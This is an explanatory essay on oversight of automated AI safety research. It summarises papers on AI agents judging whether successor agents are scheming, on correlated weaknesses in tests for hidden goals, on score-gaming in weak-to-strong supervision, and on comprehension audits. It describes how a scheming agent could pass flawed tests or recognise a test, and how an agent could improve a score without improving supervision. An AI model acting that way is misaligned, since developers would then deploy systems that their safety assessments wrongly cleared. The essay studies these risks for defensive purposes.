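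### Judging whether the next system is safe

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents research whether their successors are safe. No computer can check the conclusions of this research. Researchers combine the agents' findings into an overall safety assessment, the probability that the next agent is not scheming. A scheming agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

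The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so it concerns ordinary mistakes. It distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what is correct in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different AI system, reasonable experts may disagree, and people's judgement can be systematically wrong.

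Safety research can't avoid these judgements because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study something else and decide how relevant it is. For example, they can experiment on a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately given a fault to study it. One of the subtasks Bowkis and colleagues describe is to judge how relevant such an experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming.

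Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal and develop a test that catches it 95% of the time and never flags an honest model. Before testing the next agent, they think there is a 10% chance that it is scheming. The agent passes. If the test works equally well on this agent, the chance falls to 0.6%. If the test doesn't work on it at all, the chance stays at 10%. An expert who is 90% sure that the test carries over would put the chance at 1.6%, and one who is 50% sure would put it at 5.5%.

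Splitting the assessment into parts has settled the questions with clear answers, and the two experts could agree on every line of the code and every number in the results. They still disagree about the remaining question, which may be hard to split further. They could ask whether the hidden goal arose in a similar way in both models, or whether the next agent could recognise the test, but they would need judgement to answer those questions too.

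Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. The condition seems plausible for the example, since someone can judge the relevance of one experiment without judging the others. But easier subtasks are not quite enough, because small errors compound over many steps and someone has to combine the judgements.

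### Ten papers with the same weakness

Combining the papers' results is difficult because their uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten papers each have a test that would miss a scheming agent half the time. If the tests failed independently, a scheming agent would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. For an agent that passed them all, a 10% initial probability of scheming would then fall to about 1 in 9,000.

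Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how AI agents work, and that there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the tests are useless. A scheming agent would then pass all ten about 10% of the time, so passing them lowers the probability that an agent is scheming only to about 1 in 90. Each paper may be correct, but anyone who treats them as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of 100. More tests based on the same assumption would hardly help.

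OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts show a simple form of the same problem, since one sign error invalidated three papers. Mathematicians could trace that dependence because papers cite the results they use. In safety research, results may share an assumption that nobody has written down. Research agents that share weights and training data add further correlations, and reviewers share biases too. Researchers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but then they have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods such as debate don't solve this problem because they assume the parts are easy to recombine.

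They also expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. They argue for this claim but don't measure it, and human safety research has many of the same weaknesses. A mathematician can withdraw a false theorem, but developers might discover that a safety assessment was false only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

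### Research tasks with known answers

To test oversight of such work, researchers need fuzzy tasks whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the kind of tasks used in sandwiching, or finished research too recent for the agents to have seen in training.

Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a completed project, let them continue it, and compare their progress with that of the original researchers. Those researchers would be unusually well placed to judge an agent's attempt, although they might mark down an answer that differs from their own. Reviewers of new AI research would not have that advantage.

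Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a goal that could be measured. Bowkis and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind as an example of agents that try to improve a score people have defined. One such score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which measures how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor:

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's answers, and C is its accuracy after training on correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 81% and C is 90%, the PGR is (81 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.7.

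This is sandwiching with a weak model in place of the non-experts. A person can judge a new training method by its score without understanding why it works, as long as the correct answers stay hidden during training. People still have to answer the fuzzy questions afterwards, namely whether the agents have improved supervision or only the score, and whether the method would also work on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers. If agents start to design the scores themselves, a flaw in one score could affect all the research that relies on it.

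### What laboratories do in practice

According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no leading AI company has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Companies may use methods they don't publish. Whether any company uses such a protocol also depends on what counts as one. OpenAI's automated code reviewer, for example, works much like the critics in earlier experiments.

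Human review seems to be declining. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. They quote one OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and a second who describes having one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another copy has written. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook many of the same mistakes.

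They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. This is only indirect evidence of worse oversight, since better code might also get fewer comments.

They propose comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the product. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or development work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must know its design and behaviour thoroughly and be familiar with its main findings, but needn't explain a model's inner workings any better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work on that part stops until they can show they understand it. Because auditors would examine only a sample, the audits are better at finding teams that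 no longer understand their work than at finding a particular error.
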